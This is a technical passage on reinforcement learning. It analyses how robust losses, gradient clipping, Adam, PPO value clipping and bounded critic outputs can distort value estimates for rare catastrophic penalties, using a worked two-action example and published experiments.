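A single transition isn't enough to determine the average TD error in a state, so Patterson and colleagues train a second estimator, h, to predict it, and clip the prediction to the range from -c to c. But they train h with squared loss on unclipped errors. A sampled error of -1000 enters h's update at full size, so h needs a small step size for the same reason that an ordinary critic does.

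How much clipping remains depends on which of two update rules the critic uses. The first replaces the TD error with the clipped value of h. The second uses the raw TD error for the current state and the clipped h only in a correction for the next state. Patterson and colleagues chose the second for their control algorithm, QRC-Huber, because the first performed much worse in control. When a penalty ends the episode, there is no next state, so the correction vanishes. In the two-action example, QRC-Huber therefore makes the same update as plain squared loss, so it learns the right mean, but each catastrophe moves the estimate just as far. Good results for QRC-Huber therefore aren't evidence that a critic can safely clip individual TD errors.

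### What Patterson and colleagues' experiments show

When a critic has to share parameters among states, it can't drive the average error to zero in all of them, and the loss function affects which states have the remaining error. Patterson and colleagues compared the best solutions under each objective on several small problems. One of them, Outlier, is the random walk whose starting state has a 1% chance of giving an immediate reward of -1000. The critic represented all the states with only five features, produced by a fixed random network. The Huber objective gave a slightly lower value error than the squared one.

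The experiment measured error across all states, and it applied the Huber function to average errors. A critic can do better on such a measure by fitting the random walk more closely and the one dangerous state less closely. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would avoid the starting state's gamble, so it doesn't show that robust losses cope with rare catastrophes.

The larger gains came from problems in which very different states had to share a value. HardAlias-1 is a random walk of eight states where the first, third and last share one feature and the other five share three. HardAlias-2 has only two states, which the critic represents almost identically. On HardAlias-2, the squared objective's solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber objective's. Squared loss was slightly better on two ordinary random walks whose returns varied mildly. The Huber objective helps most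 when a large error comes from the critic's limited capacity and no single estimate could remove it.

They also prove that the squared and Huber objectives have the same solution if h uses the same features as a linear critic. At that solution, the part of the error that h can represent is zero, so clipping has no effect. Restricting h this way also gave the most accurate values in most of their test problems.

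The control experiments ran each algorithm 100 times on each of five tasks. On the cliff task, QRC-Huber did well and the squared-error version of the algorithm did badly. This fits the arithmetic for deterministic penalties, the only kind in that task. DQN, which clips individual errors, had far worse average results than QRC-Huber on four of the five tasks, although its settings were chosen from 120 combinations and QRC-Huber's from six. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the average scaled scores were 0.53 for QRC-Huber, 0.47 for the squared-error version and 0.36 for DQN. No reward in those games exceeds 1, so these scores provide little evidence about large penalties.

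### When a large error is a false one

Robust losses come from statistics, where an extreme observation may be a mistake. Yang and colleagues studied this situation in offline reinforcement learning by adding random noise to 30% of the transitions in recorded data from three simulated robots. They corrupted either the observed states, the actions, the rewards or the next states. Corrupted next states did the most damage to IQL, the algorithm they started from. A wrong next state puts a wrong value estimate into the target, and the resulting targets had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

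Their method, Robust IQL, trains the critic with the Huber loss instead of squared loss. It also normalises the observations and combines several critics. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average score rose from 43.6 to 60.0 under random corruption, and from 33.1 to 56.2 when an adversary chose the corruption. On one robot, Hopper, IQL scored 1.3 when random noise corrupted the next states, while Robust IQL scored 51.5. When Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the Huber loss lowered performance the most.

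This is a strong case for the Huber loss where extreme targets are false. But the loss depends only on the size of an error, and a corrupted -1000 has the same size as a real one. If a dataset contains both, a small threshold suppresses the real catastrophes along with the mistakes. A designer who knows which transitions are real catastrophes, perhaps because the environment marks them, could exempt those from clipping. In the two-action example, exempting only the catastrophes would make the estimate too low. With c = 1 for ordinary outcomes, their upward pull could never exceed 0.99, and the estimate would settle near -901, so the designer would need squared loss for all outcomes of that action.

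Yang and colleagues also prove that the Huber estimate approaches the correct average target as the data grow, even when the noise has infinite variance. This guarantee needs a threshold that adapts, because a fixed one fails in some problems. For example, a critic with c = 1 would value the risky action at +0.99 after any amount of data.

### Thresholds that grow with the data

Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, work out how it should adapt. A low threshold gives an estimate that extreme observations hardly disturb, but it biases the estimate when the errors are lopsided. A high threshold removes the bias and lets the disturbance back in. For the simplest case, estimating one mean from outcomes with standard deviation σ, their result says that the bias is at most

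2σ²/c

as long as c is at least 1.41σ. The bound turns the choice of threshold into a calculation. In the two-action example σ is about 99.6. To guarantee that the bias stays below 9.01, so that the risky action keeps its negative value, c would have to be about 2,200. The exact calculation requires only 99, and at 991 the bias is already zero. The bound has to hold for every distribution with the same variance, which makes it very cautious for this one.

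For n observations, Sun and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least σ√(n/t), where t sets the confidence. At t = 5, their error bound for a single mean has at most a 2% chance of failing. With 100 observations, this gives a threshold of about 445 and a fixed point of about -3.5, which preserves the order of the actions. By about 500 observations, the threshold passes 991 and the method coincides with squared loss. Adaptive Huber regression would therefore sensibly protect this critic from large jumps early on and gradually remove that protection, whereas common code keeps the threshold fixed at c = 1.

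The standard deviation σ is unknown, and a critic's past errors are a poor guide to it. Before the first catastrophe, the outcomes of the risky action are all +1 and their standard deviation is zero. A threshold fitted to those data would be tiny when the first -1000 arrives. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which has the same weakness if the sample contains no catastrophe. A designer can get a better estimate of σ from the specification. With penalty L, ordinary gain g and the smallest relevant risk p, the standard deviation is (L + g)√(p(1 - p)).

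In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm divides each error by an estimate of the noise in that situation, then applies a Huber loss whose threshold starts low and rises as the learner gathers data on similar states and actions. They prove that the algorithm's worst-case bound on the total reward lost during learning is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features and that limits on the size of the noise are known. A neural critic with changing features and a copied default threshold meets none of these conditions.

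### From Atari defaults to recent designs

c = 1 is popular largely because it worked well on Atari with the optimizer used at the time. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained DQN on 60 Atari games with Huber and squared loss and two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Huber loss tended to do better with RMSProp, which the original DQN used, but squared loss with the newer Adam gave the best results of the four combinations. It also did best on four classic control tasks and the five MinAtar games. However, *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) found no advantage for squared loss in a more elaborate Atari agent.

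The disagreement matters less for catastrophe penalties than it might seem. As Obando-Ceron and Castro note, Atari experiments usually clip the rewards as well, so the critic's errors are rarely extreme under either loss. Their results do undermine the idea that a deep critic needs a Huber loss to train stably. A designer who drops it to avoid clipping the error from a rare penalty may lose nothing on ordinary tasks, but would still have to handle the large gradients that the penalty produces.

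Some recent work goes further than the Huber loss in playing down large errors. Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, objects that neither the Huber loss nor gradient clipping completely excludes faulty data. His algorithm passes values through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 at the bottom of an estimated range of returns and towards 1 at the top. In the simplest variant, the update is proportional to

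S(y) - S(v)

where S is the sigmoid, y the target and v the estimate. Beyond the range, making the target more extreme has almost no further effect. A second variant multiplies the TD error by a factor that approaches zero when the estimate nears either end of the range. The full method blends the two and stacks several sigmoids, so that updates shrink at several levels of value. In simulated robot tasks it learned more stably than its competitors, including when Kobayashi added noise to the rewards.

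The design rests on the assumption that a very large TD error is probably noise, which is wrong when the error comes from a real catastrophe. Its effect on the two-action example depends on the range. In the simplest variant, with the sharpness setting from the experiments, the fixed point is the value v at which S(v) equals the average of S(y). If the range runs from -1 to 1, that value is about +0.89, and the critic rates the risky action higher. If the range runs from -1000 to 1, it is about -54, six times as far below zero as the true mean, because +1 now lies on the flat upper end of the curve, where a small drop in S corresponds to a large drop in value. An agent using this critic would turn down a gain of 1 at a catastrophe risk of 1 in 6,800, although the correct cut-off for a penalty of 1,000 is 1 in 1,001.

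## Gradient clipping and the optimizer's step size

A critic trained with squared loss may still have a cap on its updates, because many programs shorten the gradient after computing it. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, define this operation as

g ← g × min(1, k/‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the whole batch, ‖g‖ is its length across all parameters, and k is the clipping norm. A gradient shorter than k passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length k.

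The Huber loss caps each error separately, whereas norm clipping rescales the average gradient of the whole batch. A single catastrophe therefore reduces the weight of every transition in its batch. If a batch of 32 transitions has a gradient of length 27.5 and the clipping threshold k is 10, all 32 count at 36% of their normal weight. In methods that train on their latest experience, these transitions may include the steps that led to the catastrophe. If the program clips the actor and critic gradients together, the policy's update shrinks as well.

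When the batch size is one and the critic is a single number, the gradient's norm equals the size of the error, so clipping the norm at k has the same fixed point as a Huber loss with c = k.

### A rare penalty in a batch

Suppose each batch holds 32 outcomes of the risky action from the two-action example. About 72.5% of batches contain no catastrophe, and their average error is 1 - v. Each catastrophe lowers the average by 1001/32, or about 31.3. With k = 10, clipping therefore affects the 27.5% of batches that contain a catastrophe and leaves the others alone. The average update is zero when

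0.725 × (1 - v) = 0.275 × 10

which gives v = -2.79 instead of -9.01. The critic still prefers the safe action, with less than a third of the correct margin. At k = 0.5 the fixed point is +0.81, and the preference flips. The dividing line is k = 2.64.

A Huber loss with c = 10 put the estimate at +0.90, so norm clipping with the same number does much less damage. Averaging has already reduced the catastrophe's error from about -1000 to about -31 before the limit applies. Larger batches dilute it further:

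| Batch size | Batches with a catastrophe | Fixed point at k = 10 | Fixed point at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +0.90 | +0.99 |
| 32 | 27.5% | -2.79 | +0.81 |
| 100 | 63.4% | -7.62 | -8.87 |
| 256 | 92.4% | -8.76 | -7.21 |

The last column changes abruptly because a very small k makes the critic track the median of the batch averages. At a batch size of 68, slightly more than half of the batches contain no catastrophe, and the fixed point is +0.51. At 69, more than half contain at least one, and the fixed point drops to -13.0. Changing the batch size to fit a new graphics card may therefore change which action the critic scores highest.

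In a real problem, most samples in a batch come from other states. If the batch contains at most one outcome of the risky action, and the other gradients are small, averaging divides that outcome's error by the batch size B. Clipping the average gradient at k then works like a Huber threshold of kB. For k = 10 and B = 32, the threshold is 320 and the fixed point is -2.23, close to the earlier result.

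For a neural network the error also multiplies ∇Q, the gradient of the estimate, so the equivalent threshold is roughly

kB/‖∇Q‖

The preference in the example remains if this exceeds 99. With k = 10 and B = 32, it falls below 99 once ‖∇Q‖ rises above about 3.2. Since ‖∇Q‖ depends on the network and changes during training, a value of k that worked in one project is little evidence that it will work in another. If the code sums the loss over the batch instead of averaging it, the factor B disappears.

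### The speed limit for a certain penalty

If an action always brings the penalty, clipping limits how fast the critic learns without changing the value it converges to. One step of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by at most αk, the learning rate times the clipping threshold. For a linear critic whose features have length 1, the estimate also changes by at most αk. With α = 0.001 and k = 10, the limit is 0.01 per update, so a critic that starts at 0 needs at least 100,000 updates to reach -1000. Without clipping, it would come within 1 of -1000 after 6,905 updates.

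Koloskova and colleagues derive the same limit in general, showing that the number of updates is at least the initial distance divided by the product of step size and clipping norm. They show that with exact gradients, clipping only changes the length of each step, so the method still reaches the right solution. The delay from clipping is a minor part of the total training time for many losses, but it is large for losses like this one, where each unclipped step would shrink the remaining error by a constant fraction.

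Raising α in inverse proportion to k keeps the maximum speed unchanged. In a test on a standard classification dataset, Koloskova and colleagues found that smaller clipping norms allowed larger step sizes, which made training faster overall. But a larger α fixes only the delay. When the penalty is rare, it brings the critic to the same wrong value sooner.

### What the theory implies for k

For noisy gradients, Koloskova and colleagues prove that clipping can leave an error of order

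min{σ, σ²/k}

where σ is the standard deviation of the batch gradient. They measure this error as the length of the true gradient at the point where training stops. For a one-number critic with squared loss, that is simply the distance between the estimate and the true mean. No choice of step size removes it. In their experiments, a smaller step size brought unclipped training closer to the solution but did not help clipped training, which offers a practical clue when a critic stalls at a suspicious value.

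The proof that the error is unavoidable uses a random target that equals -a with a small probability and 0 otherwise. This is the two-action example with both outcomes shifted by 1, so the bound applies directly to the catastrophe case. With 32 outcomes per batch, σ is 17.6, and at k = 10 the bound is also 17.6, up to a constant factor. The actual error is 6.2. σ²/k falls below 9.01 only when k reaches about 34, which puts the fixed point at -8.08. The bound is cautious, since k = 2.64 is enough to preserve the order of the actions, but it gives a sensible setting.

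Larger batches help because they reduce σ, but not if the program clips each transition's gradient before averaging, as privacy-preserving training does. Koloskova and colleagues show that larger batches then reduce only the noise and leave the bias unchanged. The Huber loss behaves the same way.

*Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) proves that clipping at a fixed norm k leaves an unavoidable excess loss in the worst case. If the noise has finite variance σ², this excess is of order Rσ²/k, where R is the initial distance from the solution, so halving the excess requires doubling k. If the noise has a tail index of 1.5, extreme values are common enough to make its variance infinite. The excess then falls only with the square root of k, so halving it requires quadrupling k.

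They also show that choosing the clipping norm k according to the length of the run removes the excess. If the variance is finite, k should grow with the square root of the number of updates, so a run 100 times as long needs a k ten times as large. In simulations with lopsided noise and up to a million samples, the error levelled off under every fixed k, at a lower level for larger k. It kept falling when k grew with the length of the run.

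*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) also bases k on how confident the designer wants to be that the guarantee holds. k is set so that the chance of noise exceeding the clipping norm in any one step is δ/(4T), where T is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. For 100,000 steps and δ = 5%, that chance is one in eight million. In the two-action example with batches of 32, this rule gives k ≈ 178. Even a batch with six catastrophes stays within that limit, so clipping guards against freak events and hardly ever affects an ordinary catastrophe.

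These theorems concern a fixed loss, whereas a critic's targets move as it learns. Still, they support making the clipping norm large compared with the gradients that carry real information. A designer who sets the penalty knows the largest genuine error in advance, which the theory does not assume. Koloskova and colleagues note that the bias in their two-outcome problem vanishes once k exceeds that error.

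### Adam's own limit

Most deep critics use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, write its update as

m ← β₁m + (1 - β₁)g

w ← β₂w + (1 - β₂)g²

θ ← θ - αm/√w

where m is a running average of the gradient and w a running average of its square. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The memory of w then covers roughly the last 1,000 updates.

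Under Adam, if the gradient g is constant, m equals g and √w equals the size of g, so each parameter moves by α per update however large the error is. Multiplying all gradients by the same factor scales m and √w equally, so the factor cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Clipping every gradient to a tenth of its length therefore has almost no effect.

Adam itself now limits the speed of learning. At α = 0.001, a critic that consists of one number needs about a million updates to reach -1000, whether k is 10 or absent. A linear critic with 256 equal features and a feature vector of norm 1 needs about 62,500, because all 256 weights move at once. Changes in a network's hidden layers can speed this up further.

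At the common settings, the update rule can't move a parameter by more than about 7.3α in one step, whatever the sequence of gradients. A single enormous gradient after a long quiet period moves it by only 3.2α in the first step, and by about 32α in total as the running average fades. These distances don't depend on the gradient's exact size, so a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of a thousand.

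In the two-action example with a batch size of one, dividing by √w shifts the fixed point only slightly. For small step sizes, the estimate settles at about -8.5, close to the true mean. Adam's running average of squared gradients, w, covers about ten catastrophes at any time, so √w stays fairly steady and Adam divides ordinary and catastrophic gradients by similar amounts.

If the catastrophe is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, with a probability of 0.0001 and a penalty of 100,000, the true mean is still about -9.0. But 10,000 updates typically pass between catastrophes, so the last one has largely faded from Adam's running averages when the next occurs. If the estimate starts at the correct value, the ordinary outcomes in such an interval raise it by roughly 900α, and the catastrophe lowers it by about 32α. The estimate therefore climbs almost to +1, and the critic ranks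 the risky action higher even when training uses neither Huber loss nor clipping.

Reddi and colleagues identified this mechanism using a problem in which every third gradient is a large number C and the other two are -1. The best point in the allowed range from -1 to 1 is -1, but with a short enough memory Adam ends up at +1, the worst point. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure with randomly timed gradients. In its test, a large gradient appears with probability 1/500, and β₂ is 0.99, which gives a memory of only about 100 updates.

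Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, argue that Adam fails in Reddi and colleagues' example because the problem is constructed after Adam's settings are fixed, whereas practitioners can tune the settings to a given problem. They prove that Adam converges if β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem and rises as batches get smaller. Adam can diverge if β₂ is below this threshold. Even when β₂ is above it, noise may leave an error, which shrinks as β₂ approaches 1.

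For a catastrophe penalty, this suggests choosing β₂ so that the memory spans several catastrophes. In the rarer version of the example, β₂ = 0.99999 would cover about 100,000 updates and bring the estimate back to about -8.5, but w would adapt slowly to everything else. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a larger β₂ is not always better once training converges.

Reddi and colleagues address this problem with AMSGrad, which divides by the largest w so far, so a catastrophe's effect on the denominator never fades. But after one gradient of 1,000, an ordinary gradient of 1 moves the parameter by only about α/32 for the rest of training. Another modification, used in the 2025 test, delays the normalisation by one step so that a rare gradient no longer inflates its own denominator. This method converged where Adam failed, but it also removes Adam's step bound, so the first catastrophe after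 a quiet period can cause an enormous jump in the parameter.

Norm clipping prevents a single large gradient from shrinking Adam's later steps. Without clipping, one gradient of 1,000 among gradients of about 1 keeps ordinary steps below half their normal size for some 5,800 updates. However, Adam can't undo the bias that clipping introduces, because clipping shrinks the gradients of only some batches. With k = 10 and batches of 32, the fixed point stays at about -2.8. Zhu and Huang (2026), in *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods*, describe the same tradeoff in their analysis of heavy-tailed noise, where clipping makes the noise better behaved but adds a bounded bias.

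### PPO's value clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, often adds a limit of another kind. PPO collects a round of experience and then trains on it several times. Many implementations restrict how far the critic may move from its estimate at the start of the round, V_old. With y as the target and ε as the permitted change, the loss for one state is

max{(V - y)², (clip(V, V_old - ε, V_old + ε) - y)²}

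Once V has moved more than ε towards the target, the second term is larger and doesn't change with V, so that transition's gradient is zero until the next round. Other transitions can still move the estimate further, so the limit is soft. At ε = 0.2, a critic that moves by ε each round needs 5,000 rounds to reach -1000, or about ten million steps of experience at 2,048 steps per round.

Value clipping can also shift the fixed point. Suppose the policy always chooses the risky action in a given state, each round contains 32 outcomes, and the critic trains until it reaches their average or the edge of the permitted band. The calculation is then the same as for norm clipping with k = 0.2. Most rounds contain no catastrophe and push the estimate up, while rounds with a catastrophe can lower it by only 0.2, so the estimate settles at +0.92. With a single gradient step per round, value clipping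 would have no effect, because V starts at V_old.

A wrong value in this state affects PPO less than it affects a method that ranks actions by Q. PPO compares the critic's estimate with what actually happened, so the -1000 still affects the policy update directly. The harm is greater in earlier states, where the critic's estimate replaces outcomes that have not yet occurred.

There is little evidence that value clipping is worth this risk. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* compared implementation choices by training more than 250,000 agents on five continuous control tasks. Value clipping lowered performance regardless of the threshold, and the paper advises against using it. Those tasks have no rare, enormous penalties, so the result doesn't measure the bias calculated here, but it removes the main argument for keeping the limit.

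### A risk-averse critic with a capped exponent

Some critics aim below the mean on purpose, so that bad outcomes count for more than their probability. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, train such an agent on the entropic risk measure,

(1/b) × log E[e^(bG)]

where G is the return and b sets the attitude to risk. Near b = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and negative values of b make the agent cautious. At b = -0.01, the risky action in the two-action example has a value of about -540 instead of -9.01, because the catastrophe contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

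Such factors make training unstable. In a pole-balancing task, Granados and Pacheco found that a network that learned the exponential directly had vanishing gradients for cautious settings and exploding gradients for risk-seeking ones. Their critic therefore learns the logarithm of the exponential. Each transition's update still carries an exponential weight. To limit it for a cautious agent, they subtract the smallest exponent in the batch from all the others and then clip the results. In their robot experiments, they clip to the range from -5 to 5, so the largest possible weight is e⁵, or about 148.

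This caps the very term that makes the critic sensitive to bad outcomes. The effect on the two-action example, for batches that include at least one safe action, depends strongly on b:

| Risk setting b | Correct risk-averse value | Fixed point with the exponent clipped at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.0025 | -41.5 | -41.5 |
| -0.01 | -540 | -60 |
| -0.05 | -908 | -12 |

At the mildest setting, the catastrophe's exponent stays below 5, so clipping changes nothing. At the other two, the capped weight can shift b times the value by only about 0.6, so a larger b lowers the value by less. Beyond a certain point, raising b to make the critic more cautious therefore makes it less pessimistic. The critic still ranks the safe action first in each row. All three settings come from the range that Granados and Pacheco searched in their robot tasks, although the returns in those tasks have a different scale.

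Granados and Pacheco tested their method on three simulated robot tasks, adding random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7 or 10 to certain regions. The agent learned to avoid those regions and did better on every task than an earlier exponential actor-critic without these safeguards. The results support the method for this milder kind of risk, but none of the tasks had a rare catastrophe, where the cap matters most. Removing the bias at b = -0.01 in the two-action example would require a cap of about 15.4 on the exponent, which allows weights of nearly five million. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that training may be unstable in some settings even with their safeguards.

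## Bounded outputs and clipped targets

Some critics cannot output a very negative value, whatever the loss and optimizer. Designers restrict a critic's range because it learns partly from its own estimates, so one absurd value can spread from state to state and grow. For a scalar critic, which outputs a single number, they commonly either squash the network's raw output with an S-shaped function that levels off at the ends of the range, or leave the output unbounded and clip the target, which moves any target outside the range to the nearest end. With the same range, the two methods can lead to opposite decisions in the two-action example.

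### Squashed outputs and saturation

The usual squashing functions are the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from -1 to 1. To cover returns from -1000 to 1000, a critic can turn its raw output u into the estimate

v = 1000 · tanh(u)

The slope of this curve is 1000 · (1 - tanh²(u)), which is greatest at u = 0 and shrinks towards both ends. The estimate reaches -990 at u = -2.65, where the slope is 2% of its maximum. When the estimate is -999, the slope is 0.2% of its maximum, and no finite u gives exactly -1000.

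With squared loss, one update changes u in proportion to

(y - v) × slope

Suppose an action always brings the penalty of -1000, and this is also the lowest value the critic can output. As the estimate nears this floor, the error and the slope of the output function shrink together, so halving the remaining distance cuts the update to about a quarter. The estimate covers most of the distance quickly and then almost stops moving. This rarely affects the agent's choice, since an estimate of -900 usually deters it as well as -1000 would.

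Saturation is more serious when the estimate is near the bound opposite the target. If bootstrapping has raised the estimate to +999 and the target is -1000, the error is about twice as large as it would be from an estimate of 0, but the update to u is about 250 times smaller. The critic can then greatly overestimate the value of a dangerous state for a very long time.

Saturation is common in actors, the networks that choose actions. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous control whose actor passes its actions through tanh. In a trained policy, 46.4% of the sampled raw actions lay where tanh's slope was below 0.05. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) tested whether this is harmful by adding a term to the actor's loss whose gradient lacks the slope factor. The change did not help in a driving simulator or on a cart task whose best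 actions all lie at the limits. On the cart task, ordinary SAC already came within a few percent of a hand-calibrated reference. These results are reassuring about a critic that only has to get close to its floor, but they are little evidence about one stuck at the wrong end of its range.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added the square of the actor's raw output to the actor's loss to keep it away from the flat ends. In a critic, the same term would pull every estimate towards the middle of the range, and the most negative ones hardest. A wider range is a better remedy. With 2000 · tanh(u), the slope at -1000 is still 75% of its maximum. However, a wider range makes estimates near zero harder to tell apart, and the two-action example depends on that distinction. With a range of ±1000, the estimates 0 and -9.01 differ by only 0.009 in raw output,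 and doubling the range halves that difference.

### Cross-entropy loss and QT-Opt

A different loss removes the vanishing slope altogether. Let q be the estimate's position in the range, with 0 at the floor and 1 at the top, and let z be the target's position on the same scale. The cross-entropy loss is

-z log q - (1 - z) log(1 - q)

Its derivative with respect to q is (q - z)/(q(1 - q)). If q is the sigmoid of u, then q has the slope q(1 - q), which cancels the denominator. The gradient with respect to u is simply

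q - z

so the update depends on the error alone, however flat the curve is. The same works for tanh, which is a sigmoid stretched to the range from -1 to 1.

The table compares the two losses for an action whose return is always -1000. The critic outputs 1000 · tanh(u) and starts at 0. The step size is 0.1, and the squared loss uses returns divided by 1000 so that the first step is the same for both losses.

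| Estimate | Slope, as a share of its maximum | Updates with squared loss | Updates with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -500 | 75% | 9 | 8 |
| -900 | 19% | about 150 | about 50 |
| -990 | 2% | about 12,800 | about 510 |
| -999 | 0.2% | about 1.25 million | about 5,000 |

When the output is already close to the floor, moving it ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many updates with squared loss and about ten times as many with cross-entropy.

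*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used this loss to train robot arms to grasp objects from camera images, starting from 580,000 recorded attempts. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, so returns lay between 0 and 1. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how the critic's output went through a sigmoid. Kalashnikov's group found cross-entropy more stable than the squared difference. After further training on new attempts, the robots grasped 96% of the unfamiliar test objects.

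Cross-entropy needs targets inside the critic's output range. Suppose the range is -10 to 10 and the target for an action is always -1000. Then z is -49.5, and q - z can never reach zero because q stays between 0 and 1. Every update lowers u by at least 49.5α, and the network also uses the growing weights to compute values for other states. With squared loss, the updates shrink as the sigmoid flattens.

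A rare catastrophe does not cause this runaway on average, because the average gradient depends only on the average target. In the two-action example, the average target is -9.01, which is inside the range, so the critic's fixed point is correct. But if the catastrophe always follows from a state, that state's average target is outside the range, and the designer has to widen the range or clip the targets.

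QT-Opt itself came close to this problem. To encourage quick grasps, Kalashnikov and colleagues penalized every step before the end of an attempt by 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failed attempt that uses all 20 steps has a return of roughly -0.4, which is below the critic's minimum of 0. They acknowledged that targets could leave the critic's range but found that this did not happen in practice. Bootstrapping limits how far targets can leave it, because the next state's value comes from the same sigmoid and can't be negative, so no target can fall below -0.05. In a test on recorded data, the step penalty raised the success rate from 53% to 63%, probably because it only has to give slow successes lower values than quick ones, and those values lie inside the range. A collision penalty of -1000 would not fit, and stretching the range to include it would leave only a thousandth of the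 range between a successful grasp and a failed one.

### Bounding before and after averaging

Suppose two critics both have the range -10 to 10 and learn the risky action's value in the two-action example with squared loss. One outputs 10 · tanh(u) and trains on the original targets, +1 and -1000. On average, an update changes its raw output in proportion to

(-9.01 - v) × slope

The slope depends on the current estimate and not on the target, so it scales the gradients from ordinary outcomes and catastrophes equally. These gradients still balance at the average, -9.01, and this critic rates the safe action higher. A target of -1000 lies far outside the critic's range, but the critic only has to represent the average.

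The other critic has a free output and clips each target to the range first. The catastrophe arrives as -10, and the average target is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-10) = +0.89

so this critic prefers the risky action. In general, if the floor is -F, the critic learns (1 - p)g - pF. This is negative only if F exceeds g(1 - p)/p, which is 99 here. The catastrophe penalty and the Huber threshold have to exceed the same number.

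| Lowest value allowed | Squashed output, original targets | Free output, clipped targets |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | approaches -5 | +0.94 |
| -10 | -9.01 | +0.89 |
| -50 | -9.01 | +0.49 |
| -100 | -9.01 | -0.01 |
| -500 | -9.01 | -4.01 |
| -1000 | -9.01 | -9.01 |

The squashed critic ranks the actions correctly even with a floor of -5, which excludes the true mean. Kobayashi's sigmoid method transforms each target before averaging, which is why its fixed point depended so strongly on the chosen range. The categorical critic C51 also moves each out-of-range return to the nearest end of its range before averaging.

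The squashed critic's advantage has practical limits. A catastrophe still enters the update at full size, multiplied by the factor of 10 in the output. At v = 0, one catastrophe moves u by 10,000α. With α = 0.001, that takes u from 0 to -10, where the slope is less than a hundred-millionth of its maximum, and the estimate stays at -10 whatever happens afterwards. An agent using this critic would then reject the risky action even if the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. With α = 0.00001, the same catastrophe moves u by only 0.1, but the estimate then takes about 20,000 updates to halve its remaining distance to -9.01, because the slope there is only 19% of its maximum.

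In a network, the slope also weights each state's error, so the dangerous states, which lie near the floor, have the least influence on the shared parameters.

The advantage also disappears in the variant with a doomed state, where the penalty comes one step later. The doomed state's estimate can't go below -10, and this bound applies before the preceding state averages over its possible outcomes, so the risky action's value is about +0.89, as with clipped targets. A squashed critic with a narrow range is therefore reliable only when the chance event and the penalty occur in the same transition.

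### Bounds from the reward range

A designer who knows the lowest and highest possible rewards can calculate a range for the critic. The discounted weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 - γ), so every return lies between

r_min/(1 - γ) and r_max/(1 - γ)

Andrychowicz and colleagues applied this to a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift objects to a goal. The arm received a reward of -1 for each step on which the object was not at the goal and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.98, they clipped the critic's targets to the range from -50 to 0. All true returns for these rewards fall within that range, so the clip removes only errors.

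Such a range is valid only for the rewards used to calculate it. In the pushing task, the arm learned to press the box into the table so that the simulated contact forces pushed the box out onto the goal. To stop this, the researchers added a penalty for the squared depth of penetration. With this penalty, returns can fall below -50, outside the range based on the original rewards.

Suppose someone adds a collision penalty of -1000 to this setup and keeps the clip. A ten-step route to the goal is worth about -9.1, and a twenty-step route about -16.6. If the short route carries a 1% risk of an immediate collision, its true value is about -19, so the long route is better. With the collision clipped to -50, the short route appears to be worth about -9.6, so the agent takes it.

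*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) builds a similar range into the critic's output. Its agents divide a task into subgoals, and a negative sigmoid keeps each critic's output between -H and 0, where H was usually 20 to 30 for agents with two levels. The stated advantage is that the critic needn't learn precise values for the many irrelevant actions far from the goal. This makes sense when all bad actions are just useless, but if some are catastrophic, the lower bound gives them nearly the same value as the useless ones.

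*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bellman backups converge to the same values with or without clipping if the bounds are valid, meaning that the true optimal value of every action lies between them. A Bellman backup replaces each action's value with its expected reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. Each round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. If a backup lands outside the bounds, clipping moves it closer to the true value, which reduces the error further. Once all values are correct, neither the backup nor the clip changes them.

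The proof assumes that the backup averages over outcomes before clipping. In the two-action example, -10 and 10 are valid bounds because the true values of the actions are 0 and -9.01. An exact backup of the risky action gives -9.01, which clipping does not change. If a program instead clips each sampled target, -1000 becomes -10 before any averaging, and the estimate ends at +0.89. Bounds that are valid for expected values can therefore be invalid for individual outcomes. To be safe with sampled targets, the range has to include every possible return, which here means extending it down to -1000.

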